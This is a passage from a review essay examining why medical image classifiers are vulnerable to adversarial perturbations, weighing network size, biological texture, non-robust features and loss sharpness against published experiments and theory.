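To explain why larger networks were more fragile, Rodriguez and colleagues drew each network's decision boundaries, the borders between regions where it gives different answers. They used t-SNE, a method for arranging high-dimensional data on a plane, to plot each image as a point based on the output of the network's last fully connected layer. They then fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier to the points and coloured the map by its answers. ResNet-50's points lay closer to the border than CBR-LargeT's, which the researchers took as the reason for ResNet-50's sensitivity.

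This is weak evidence. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve larger distances, and the spacing between groups can change with its settings and random starting point. The border on the map is the nearest-neighbour classifier's, not the network's. Even an accurate map of the last layer wouldn't show how far a change in the pixels moves an image in that layer, which is what matters for an attack. If small pixel changes move the image a long way, a point far from the border can still cross it easily.

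Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that flattening the data loses information. They could have avoided the problem by computing each image's margin and gradient norm, which would also have shown whether CBR-LargeT was robust because of large margins or small gradients.

### The same networks on natural images

The dissertation repeats the experiment on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, both in full and cut down to two and four classes to match the medical tasks. It replaces CBR-LargeT with a plain six-layer network. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD, with the OCT results for comparison.

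| Dataset | Budget in grey levels | Plain network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 2 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 classes | 2 | 76.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 1 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| MNIST, 10 classes | 10 | 95.2 | 89.8 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| OCT, 4 classes | 2 | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

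Shallow, plain networks also have an advantage on natural images. On two-class CIFAR-10, the networks even rank strictly by depth, which they don't do on any of the medical datasets. Rodriguez therefore recommends less complex networks for natural images too.

Four-class CIFAR-10 and OCT are also useful to compare because they had the same number of classes, the same rule for choosing the target and the same budget. ResNet-50 kept 33.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on OCT, and the other networks showed no consistent gap in either direction. The OCT images were seven times as wide, which should have made them much easier to attack under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root rule. Although OCT had more training images, these results show no extra fragility in the medical task that network size could explain.

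Dermoscopy, by contrast, remains roughly two to three times as fragile as two-class CIFAR-10 after adjusting for image size. PGD reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on dermoscopy images to 43.6% with a perturbation of 0.1 grey levels (0.2 in the dissertation's table), so the median perturbation needed to flip a prediction was about 0.09 or 0.18 levels. The median for two-class CIFAR-10 was about 2.1 levels, or 0.3 after dividing by seven to account for image size.

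### A theorem in favour of large networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits noisy data with too few parameters must be steep somewhere. Suppose there are n training examples, each with a d-dimensional input x and a label y between −1 and 1, and a class of functions described by p parameters. The theorem makes three assumptions:

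- A small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited slope stays close to its average value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels are noisy. The average variance of y for a given x, written σ², is above zero.

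Then, with high probability, every function f in the class whose mean squared training error is at least τ below σ² satisfies

Lip(f) ≳ (τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

where Lip(f) is the steepest slope of f anywhere, and the symbol ≳ hides constant and logarithmic factors.

In outline, the proof starts with one fixed function, whose steepest slope is L, and n inputs randomly labeled −1 or 1. Because of isoperimetry, the function can't take both values often, so its chance of matching all the labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

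If a function fits n examples, each with d input dimensions, using about n parameters, its steepest slope must be at least about √d. Keeping the slope gentle everywhere takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the data alone.

Applied to medical imaging, the law suggests the opposite of what Ma and colleagues argue. Their dermoscopy network had 18,438 training images, about 54 times fewer than the roughly one million used for an ImageNet classifier. With the same ResNet-50, the same image size and similar noise, the minimum slope is therefore about seven times lower for the dermoscopy network.

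But this is only a minimum. Although a large network can be smooth, the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the smooth solution. The theorem also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, measured in straight-line distance, not the slope near a typical image. So it shows that a large network doesn't have to be fragile, but not whether large networks usually are.

Mathematicians are still working on the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) study other input distributions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

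### Width and depth

Experiments that vary width tend to find that wider networks are more robust. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of network, two for MNIST and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They trained each at ten widths, with fixed depth and no defence. The wider networks made fewer errors under PGD attacks at a given perturbation budget, even where extra width had stopped improving clean accuracy.

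They also did the checks that Rodriguez and colleagues' study lacks. AutoAttack showed the same trend, and a diagnostic tool that looks for six known kinds of attack failure found none. For the ResNets and one of the MNIST families, the steepest slope they could find near the test images also tended to be lower in the more robust, wider networks. The PGD attacks limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so the results may not carry over exactly to attacks that limit the change per pixel. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022), a replication study by Ali Borji, supports the same conclusion, though Gupta and colleagues point out that it relied on PGD without checking whether the attack had failed.

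Older and more theoretical work is divided. Gupta and colleagues cite a 1993 paper in which removing nodes made networks less sensitive to small input changes, and an analysis of linear models in which extra parameters can help or hurt. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, whose title describes width as good, depth as bad and initialization as "ugly".

Most of these findings would be consistent if width increased robustness and depth reduced it, in which case a ResNet-50 would be too deep rather than too large overall. Gupta and colleagues found that robustness rose when they widened their networks, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that it fell somewhat with added depth. CBR-LargeT is shallow but has up to 512 filters in a layer, compared with at most 64 in the CIFAR-style ResNets.

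Extra layers can make a network more fragile because the slopes of successive blocks multiply. A residual block computes x + h(x), so if h has a slope of at most s, the block's slope is at most 1 + s. With s = 0.1, the limit is 1.1³, or about 1.3, for the three blocks of a CIFAR-style ResNet-8, and 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6, for the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50. Real slopes are usually well below such limits, and Gupta and colleagues found the limit too loose to track robustness. The slope also matters only relative to the margin, which extra layers may enlarge too.

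### How adversarial training changes the role of size

Ordinary training optimizes a network to classify the training images correctly. Many functions do this equally well, and the loss has no term for how steep they are in directions in which real images don't vary. Extra layers may therefore add steepness without raising the training loss.

Adversarial training penalizes steepness because it computes the loss at the worst point the attack can find within the budget. The network has to separate the classes while staying nearly flat around every training image, and a small network may have no weights that do both. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, as Bubeck and Sellke summarize them, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. So extra capacity that is useless or harmful under ordinary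 training can be necessary under adversarial training.

Rodriguez and colleagues adversarially trained their four ResNets but not CBR-LargeT, which was the most robust of the undefended networks. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and test budget | Attack | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 10 | None | 94.0 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 89.9 |
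| | PGD | 82.1 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.1 |
| Dermoscopy, 1 | None | 88.1 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| | PGD | 82.4 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 74.9 |
| OCT, 4 | None | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 88.7 |
| | PGD | 47.3 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 68.0 |

The best network depends on the dataset. ResNet-8 did best on chest X-rays and dermoscopy, and ResNet-50 did best on OCT, which had the most training images and the most classes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. This is true of the best networks on chest X-rays and OCT, but on OCT, ResNet-8 had the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack.

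These results are too uneven to show a general effect of size. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, and the attacks used during training were weak. They took five or seven steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so they could move a pixel by only 50% to 70% of the limit from its starting point. Adversarial training itself clearly helped, however. On chest X-rays, the undefended ResNet-50 had 0.8% accuracy under perturbations of up to one grey level, while the adversarially trained one had 61.1% under perturbations of up to ten.

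### Could size explain a medical gap?

When researchers use the same ResNet-50 for medical and natural images, both networks have the same number of layers and parameters, so only the excess capacity beyond what each task needs can differ. If that excess caused the fragility, the easiest tasks should produce the most fragile networks.

MNIST is a clear counterexample to the idea that excess capacity makes networks fragile. It is probably the easiest task in any of these studies, and ResNet-50 is far larger than it requires, yet the network kept 97.4% accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of ten grey levels. Rodriguez calls this surprising for the same reason. MNIST may be a special case because its digits are nearly black and white, but that would mean image content matters more than spare capacity.

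The explanation also fails if excess size is measured in parameters per training image. A standard ResNet-50 has about 310 parameters per image on Ma and colleagues' fundus data, 440 on their chest X-rays and 1,280 on their dermoscopy images. It has about 470 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. That is more than on two of the three medical tasks, yet Ma and colleagues count CIFAR-10 among the datasets that are hard to attack.

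Network size also can't explain the differences within medicine. In Rodriguez and colleagues' study, fooling ResNet-50 on somewhat more than half of the images took a perturbation of about 0.1 or 0.2 grey levels on dermoscopy and nearly 2 on OCT, roughly ten to twenty times as much with the same architecture. Part of that difference may come from the harder target on OCT and its larger training set.

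Excess capacity could still contribute in some cases, for example by letting a network keep training on a small dataset long after it has fitted every image. Testing this would require training one architecture at several widths, and separately at several depths, on a medical and a natural dataset matched for image size, number of classes and clean accuracy. If Ma and colleagues are right, the gap in robustness between the two datasets should shrink as the network gets smaller. The closest existing comparison, between OCT and four-class CIFAR-10, has no consistent gap at any depth.

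## Do biological textures make medical images easier to attack?

In Rodriguez and colleagues' study, ResNet-50 was much harder to attack on OCT images than on dermoscopy images, so its vulnerability may depend partly on the images. Ma and colleagues suggest that "rich biological textures" sometimes draw a network's attention to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, where small changes can then alter its prediction.

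### What saliency maps can show

Ma and colleagues support the texture explanation with saliency maps for several medical and ImageNet images. Each map shows how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, and the area of strong response is much larger in some of the medical maps than in the ImageNet maps. They themselves consider texture only part of the explanation.

The argument is close to circular. A saliency map plots the input gradient, and the flipping threshold is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An image with many high-gradient pixels therefore has a low flipping threshold almost by definition, unless its margin is also large. The map doesn't show that texture caused the fragility.

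Researchers often rescale each gradient map so that its steepest pixel is the brightest. If Ma and colleagues did this, a large bright area means only that the gradient is evenly spread, not that it is steep. For example, if all 150,528 pixel values in an image have a gradient of 0.001, the gradients sum to about 151 and the rescaled map is bright all over. If a tenth of the values have a gradient of 0.02 and the rest have none, the sum is about 301, twice as large, but the map is mostly dark.

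A better version of the argument holds the gradient's straight-line length fixed at G. If the gradient is spread equally over k values, each entry is G/√k and the sum is √k · G, so spreading it over four times the area doubles the sum and halves the threshold. A larger salient area could contribute to fragility in this way, but showing that it does would require measuring the gradient lengths and margins, which can't be done from a few pictures.

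Saliency maps also depend heavily on the network. Rodriguez and colleagues drew maps for the small CBR-LargeT and for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, dermoscopy and OCT. CBR-LargeT's maps were concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while ResNet-50's were scattered. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast between two networks given the same CT slice of a kidney, and therefore the same texture. The adversarially trained network's map follows the anatomy, while the ordinary network's map looks almost like noise.

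A concentrated map doesn't guarantee robustness either. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, ResNet-50 had more concentrated maps than ResNet-8 but was less robust on chest X-rays and dermoscopy.

### Do textured images break first?

If texture causes fragility, networks trained on strongly textured images should fail at smaller perturbation budgets than those trained on smoother ones. None of the studies below measured texture, so this is only a rough test. Histopathology images, with their dense patterns of cells, are probably the most textured.

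The two studies that ran white-box attacks on both dermoscopy and chest X-rays got opposite results for dermoscopy. Ma and colleagues found it the most resistant of three image types under FGSM, the only attack that left enough correct answers to rank them. Rodriguez and colleagues found it the most fragile of three, and the skin-lesion network was also the easiest to fool in Wasserman's study. The studies differed in diagnoses, training sets and starting weights, and these differences can evidently outweigh any effect of image type.

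The ranking can reverse within one study. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. They set the pattern's magnitude as a percentage of the average image's magnitude. Fooling an Inception v3 took a pattern of 4% on skin lesions and chest X-rays and 6% on OCT, so OCT looks the most resistant.

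But OCT images are mostly dark, so they are small by this measure. As straight-line distances on the 0-to-255 scale, the perturbations were about 3,400 for skin lesions, 1,600 for X-rays and 900 for OCT, which makes OCT the most fragile by distance. Dividing the skin figure by √3, to allow for its three colour channels, gives about 2,000 and leaves the order unchanged. Hirano and colleagues also ran attacks that limited the change to each pixel. With the same percentages, the limits are about 15 grey levels for OCT and 10 for the other two, so OCT looks resistant again.

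*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) compared histopathology with fundus photographs and chest X-rays, using transfer attacks with perturbations of up to about 2.5 grey levels. The table shows the AUC when the surrogate and target networks had the same architecture.

| Starting weights | Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
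|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Transfer | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Transfer | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Pathology was the most affected image type when the networks started from random weights and the least affected when they started from ImageNet weights, on the same images. These results don't rank the image types by how large a perturbation it takes to flip a prediction, because a transfer attack's success also depends on how similar the attacked network is to the one used to create the attack. Bortsova and colleagues think pretraining makes networks more similar where it improves accuracy, as it did on fundus images but not on pathology. Still, testing only one of the two starting points could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about texture.

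They also randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation. At this budget, the shuffled versions lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01, so the networks were not sensitive to just any disturbance of fine detail.

Texture may matter more for whether a person notices the attack. The perturbations were faintly visible on chest X-rays and almost invisible on fundus and pathology images. Bortsova and colleagues use this to question Ma and colleagues' comparison, because perturbations of the same maximum size may be easier to see on the images where they fool the network more often.

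*Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested seven networks on four medical datasets. It describes its histopathology set as high in texture variation, but white-box attacks on convolutional networks succeeded most often on skin lesions (99.5%) and least often on chest X-rays (79.6%). These figures are weak evidence about medical classifiers, because the networks had ImageNet weights and were not fine-tuned on the medical images. Its smallest perturbation budget, 2/255, was also above the level at which Ma and colleagues' networks had already failed.

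Architecture can greatly affect robustness even when the tissue is the same. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) reports that vision transformers classified pathology slides as accurately as convolutional networks but were "orders of magnitude more robust" to attack. Transformers can still be attacked, however. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) presents attacks on large general-purpose pathology models, most of which use transformers.

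*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* instead attributes the fragility to medical images being unusually uniform, and gives OCT as its example. This doesn't strictly conflict with the texture explanation, since images can be both richly textured and similar to one another. But in Rodriguez and colleagues' study, classifiers were hardest to fool on OCT images, which is hard to square with the uniformity explanation.

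### What frequency analysis adds

Spatial frequency describes texture more precisely. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. If fine tissue texture made medical networks fragile, we would expect the perturbations that fool them to be mostly high-frequency, and more so than perturbations of natural images.

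On natural images, high frequencies are linked to fragility. *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks* (2022) summarises earlier work in which perturbations against ordinary networks had higher frequencies than those against adversarially trained ones. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by examining CIFAR-10 networks built to resist attacks or image corruption.

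The link may not be causal. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) measured the frequency spectrum of successful perturbations on ImageNet images and, as its title indicates, found that a network's robustness can be separated from the frequencies it relies on. All three studies concern natural images, so while they make it plausible that networks in general exploit fine detail, they give no reason to think medical networks do so more than others.

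### Patterns that predict the label but flip easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a more precise idea to use in place of texture. It argues that networks are fragile because they use real patterns in the data that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

For a task with two classes, let the label y be −1 or 1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an image x into a number (scaled to average zero). The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

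average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Whether it fails depends on the perturbation budget, so the same feature can be robust with a budget of half a grey level and non-robust with a budget of four.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and easy to reverse. Suppose diseased scans contain a faint checkerboard of pixels alternately one grey level brighter and one level darker, and healthy scans contain the opposite checkerboard. Random variation between pixels has a standard deviation of ten levels, so nobody can see the pattern. But averaging the pattern over the 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image reduces the random variation to 10/√1,024, or about 0.3 levels. A network that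 classified scans by the checkerboard would be right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changed every pixel by two levels could turn one pattern into the other, and the network would then be wrong just as often.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise such patterns, just as it doesn't penalise steepness.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Mouton and colleagues tested whether medical images contain useful non-robust features, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues. They took five datasets from MedMNIST, covering histopathology, chest X-rays, OCT, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound, and did the following for each:

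1. They trained a network in the ordinary way. It was a WRN-16-8, a wide variant of ResNet, with random starting weights.
2. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a target class at random. They then used 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the network give that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. A slide of healthy tissue might now carry the label "tumour", although to a pathologist it would look unchanged.
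4. They trained a new network on the altered images and their new labels only, and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

An altered image still looks like its old class, but its new label was chosen at random, so only the perturbation predicts that label. The second network therefore has to learn from the perturbations. If these were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would do no better than chance on real images.

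It did much better on all five datasets. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the share of images recognised correctly in each class, averaged across classes. On PathMNIST, the histopathology set, it was 59.2%, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-ray set, it was 81.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

The perturbations don't perfectly isolate non-robust features, because they may also add a trace of robust features that fit the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up which found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. They also ran a stricter version on natural images, relabelling each class consistently, for example every cat as a dog. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored far above chance.

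### What happens without non-robust features

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, with the same budget of 4/255, to reduce their reliance on non-robust features. This lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 points. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OCT.

They then attacked all the networks with AutoAttack at 4/255. The ordinary networks scored at or near 0% on every dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy for the adversarially trained ones.

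| Dataset | Image type | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Histopathology | 76.1 | 57.5 | 76 |
| OctMNIST | OCT | 72.6 | 59.0 | 81 |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.8 | 64.8 | 87 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 83.7 | 73.9 | 88 |
| OrganSMNIST | CT | 73.7 | 67.9 | 92 |

The histopathology results are the best support for the texture explanation in any of these comparisons. Histopathology lost the largest share of its accuracy under attack, and it also lost the most when adversarial training discouraged non-robust features. But the dispute is about undefended networks, which can't be ranked because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all of them to about zero.

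Adversarial training also helped with ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. On corrupted test images, it raised balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OCT. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained only on non-robust features performed well even on corrupted images, so a feature that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive random damage.

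The loss of clean accuracy may not be inevitable. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) found no significant loss of AUC on chest X-rays when using a large dataset and separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images. (Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the training images.) The network may still use non-robust features on clean images, though, because separate normalisation could let it process them somewhat differently from attacked ones.

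### Are natural images any different?

Ilyas and colleagues' results on natural images look much the same. The last column of the table shows how much of the ordinary network's above-chance accuracy the new network retained after learning only from perturbations. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, and its chance level is approximate.

| Dataset | Chance (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Non-robust features only (%) | Above-chance accuracy kept (%) |
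|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 11 | 88.6 | 59.2 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.3 | 63.3 | 62 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 11 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 90 |

The match between PathMNIST and CIFAR-10 is partly coincidence, since the networks and training differed. But non-robust features were at least as useful on natural images as on histopathology images. Mouton and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that medical and natural-image classifiers are fragile for a shared reason, and it does not support the claim that medical ones are more fragile.

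Medical networks could still differ from CIFAR-10 networks in how small a perturbation reverses the features. Mouton and colleagues tried only perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255, with similar results. Repeating the procedure at half a grey level, on medical images and on CIFAR-10, would show whether medical networks rely on fainter patterns.

The experiment also used a single architecture and images shrunk from 64 by 64 pixels to 32 by 32. This removed most of the fine tissue texture, so the network learned useful non-robust features without it. Higher-resolution images may contain more of these features.

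Mouton and colleagues chose not to use pretrained weights, but most medical classifiers start from ImageNet weights. There is separate evidence that these classifiers share a weakness. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) computed universal perturbations for medical networks from natural images instead of medical ones. The perturbations still fooled the networks on skin lesions, OCT and chest X-rays, so an attacker can find effective perturbations without using any biological texture.

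## Does a sharp loss landscape explain the fragility?

Besides textures and network size, Ma and colleagues attribute the fragility to the loss, which they say rises unusually steeply around medical images. They argue that an oversized network is easy to attack because its size makes the loss steeper, and they support this with plots of the loss around example images.

### How Ma and colleagues drew the plots

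Each plot starts from one image x, which Ma and colleagues moved in two directions at once:

x′ = x + ε₁g + ε₂g⊥

They plotted the classification loss for each combination of ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255. The direction g is the sign of the network's own loss gradient, and g⊥ comes from the gradients of separately trained surrogate networks. The symbol ⊥ normally means "perpendicular", but they don't describe making the two directions perpendicular. At the corner of the plot where ε₁ and ε₂ are both 8/255, a pixel has moved by 16/255 if g and g⊥ have the same sign for that pixel.

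They call the landscapes around medical images "extremely sharp" and those around natural images "flat". Neither the text nor the caption gives the number of images examined or any summary statistic, such as an average slope, so the plots can illustrate a difference but can't show that it is typical.

Moving an image along g alone is the same as running FGSM with budget ε₁, and moving it along g⊥ alone is a one-step transfer attack. The plots therefore largely repeat the attack results, with loss in place of accuracy. Like FGSM, they can also miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of four grey levels. The network classified 38% of images correctly after FGSM, but 0.2% after 20-step PGD. For more than a third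 of the images, a plot along g would have shown the answer staying the same within four levels, although nearly all of them could be flipped within that budget. The classifier may be just as easy to fool on some of the natural images whose plots look flat.

The plots also extend too far beyond the smallest perturbations. At a perturbation size of 1/255, FGSM had already fooled the fundus and chest X-ray networks on about 98% of images, so nearly all of the plotted surface for those networks lies beyond the point where the prediction changes. The height of the surface there shows the network's confidence in its wrong prediction, not the size of the perturbation needed to cause it.

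### A steep loss and a low threshold

For a two-class network with margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The predicted class changes when the margin reaches zero, where the loss is always log 2, or about 0.69. The table shows the loss of three invented networks, whose scores are exactly linear in the image, as an attack moves an image away from its starting point.

| Perturbation | A: margin 2, gradient norm 400 | B: margin 20, gradient norm 4,000 | C: margin 0.5, gradient norm 200 |
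|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.0025 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 2.13 | 20.00 | 1.70 |
| **Flipping threshold** | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Networks A and B are the two compared earlier. B's scores are ten times as large as A's, and the same perturbation fools both. Network C's loss rises the most gently of the three, and C is the easiest to fool.

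Even the ranking by steepness depends on where one measures the slope. At the original image, the slope of the loss is about 48 per unit of perturbation for A and about 0.000008 for B, because B is so confident that a tiny change hardly affects its loss. Well past the threshold, B's loss is ten times as steep as A's.

Loss is also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. In a 1,000-class network, the correct class can stop being the top prediction at any probability between 0.5 and 0.001, which corresponds to a loss between 0.69 and 6.9. A loss of 3 therefore means a wrong prediction on a two-class medical task, but the prediction can still be right on ImageNet.

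### How long training inflates scores

Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by making its scores larger. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate its training data, gradient descent makes its weights grow without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the classifier's answers, converges to that of the separator with the largest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, also describes late training as growth in scale with a slow rotation.

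Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the norm of its last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The loss on validation images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The network was more confident about the mistakes it still made.

A two-class medical task is a likely place for this to happen. Ma and colleagues trained their networks for 300 passes through the data according to the accepted version of their paper, or 200 according to the first version. A pretrained ResNet-50 may well fit every training image on such a task, whereas standard ImageNet networks usually don't fit all of theirs. Ma and colleagues report neither training accuracy nor the size of the scores, so the explanation remains a guess. It is consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' finding that,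 on the same tasks, attacked networks gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%.

The factor of ten in the example is an illustration, since the last layer in the CIFAR-10 experiment only doubled. But when several layers grow, the effects multiply. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c to the power of the number of layers. Doubling the weights of such a network with three layers makes its scores eight times as large.

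Longer training may make the loss steeper while also increasing the size of the perturbation needed to change a classifier's answer. Lyu and Li proved that, once the networks they studied have fitted the training data, the margin relative to the size of the weights tends to keep growing. In their experiments, longer training also increased the straight-line distance needed to change the answer, on both training and test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by contrast, found that training past the point of lowest loss damaged robustness. The effect apparently depends on the network and the data, and a loss plot can't show whether longer training helped or hurt robustness.

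### Measuring fragility without the scale

The flipping-threshold formula avoids the problem, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the ratio of margin to gradient norm. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents an attack based on this ratio. At each step, the attack estimates which rival class has the nearest boundary and moves the image there, while also pulling it towards the original image. Whenever the classifier's answer changes, the attack moves the image part of the way back to the original and searches again for a smaller perturbation. Croce and Hein proved that rescaling all the scores doesn't change the attack's result.

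The attack estimates a separate threshold for each image, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every budget. Ma and colleagues could have run it on medical and natural-image networks and reported the two distributions of thresholds instead of the landscape plots.

AutoAttack includes another scale-free loss, which Croce and Hein call the difference-of-logits ratio. It divides the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. A two-class network has no third score, so this loss doesn't work on the tasks discussed here. PGD on the plain margin works because it uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

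A flat loss can be as misleading as a steep one. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks had smaller gradients and resisted gradient-based attacks better, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still fooled them. It concludes that extra capacity brings no real robustness. That conclusion may be too broad, since Gupta and colleagues later used stronger checks and found a real benefit from width, but small gradients clearly did not establish robustness.

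### Is sharpness a cause?

If "sharp" means only that a small perturbation raises the loss a lot, then sharpness describes fragility and can't explain it. Curvature is a better candidate for a cause. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes, so two networks with the same loss and gradient at an image can differ in curvature.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how curvature affects the smallest straight-line perturbation r that changes a two-class network's answer. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, ‖g‖ the straight-line length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image, then

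r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

When c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the guaranteed distance falls from 1 with almost no curvature to 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. Curvature helps an attacker because the loss gets steeper as the perturbation grows.

They then tested whether lowering the curvature makes a network more robust. They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 20 passes with a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short step, then attacked them with 20-step PGD, changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

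| Network | Images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Attacked | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Wide ResNet | Clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| Wide ResNet | Attacked | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The gain doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. On the wide network, a gradient-free attack did less damage than 100-step PGD, leaving 44.5% accuracy compared with 41.1%.

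This is good evidence that curvature is more than a by-product of fragility, although the penalty may also have changed the margins and gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) later found that these properties are hard to separate. Penalising the size of the gradient reduced normalised curvature more than a thousandfold, and so did adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had slightly higher curvature than the one with the gradient penalty.

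The curvature of the loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Network B in the earlier example has linear scores, but its loss still curves because of the logarithm. A quadratic approximation at the original image, along the attack direction, gives B a flipping threshold of about 6.5, more than six times the whole pixel range, while the true value is 0.005. For network A, the same calculation gives 0.0058, which is close. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure curvature over a finite step instead of at a single point, but this helps with a very confident network only if the step reaches far enough towards the boundary.

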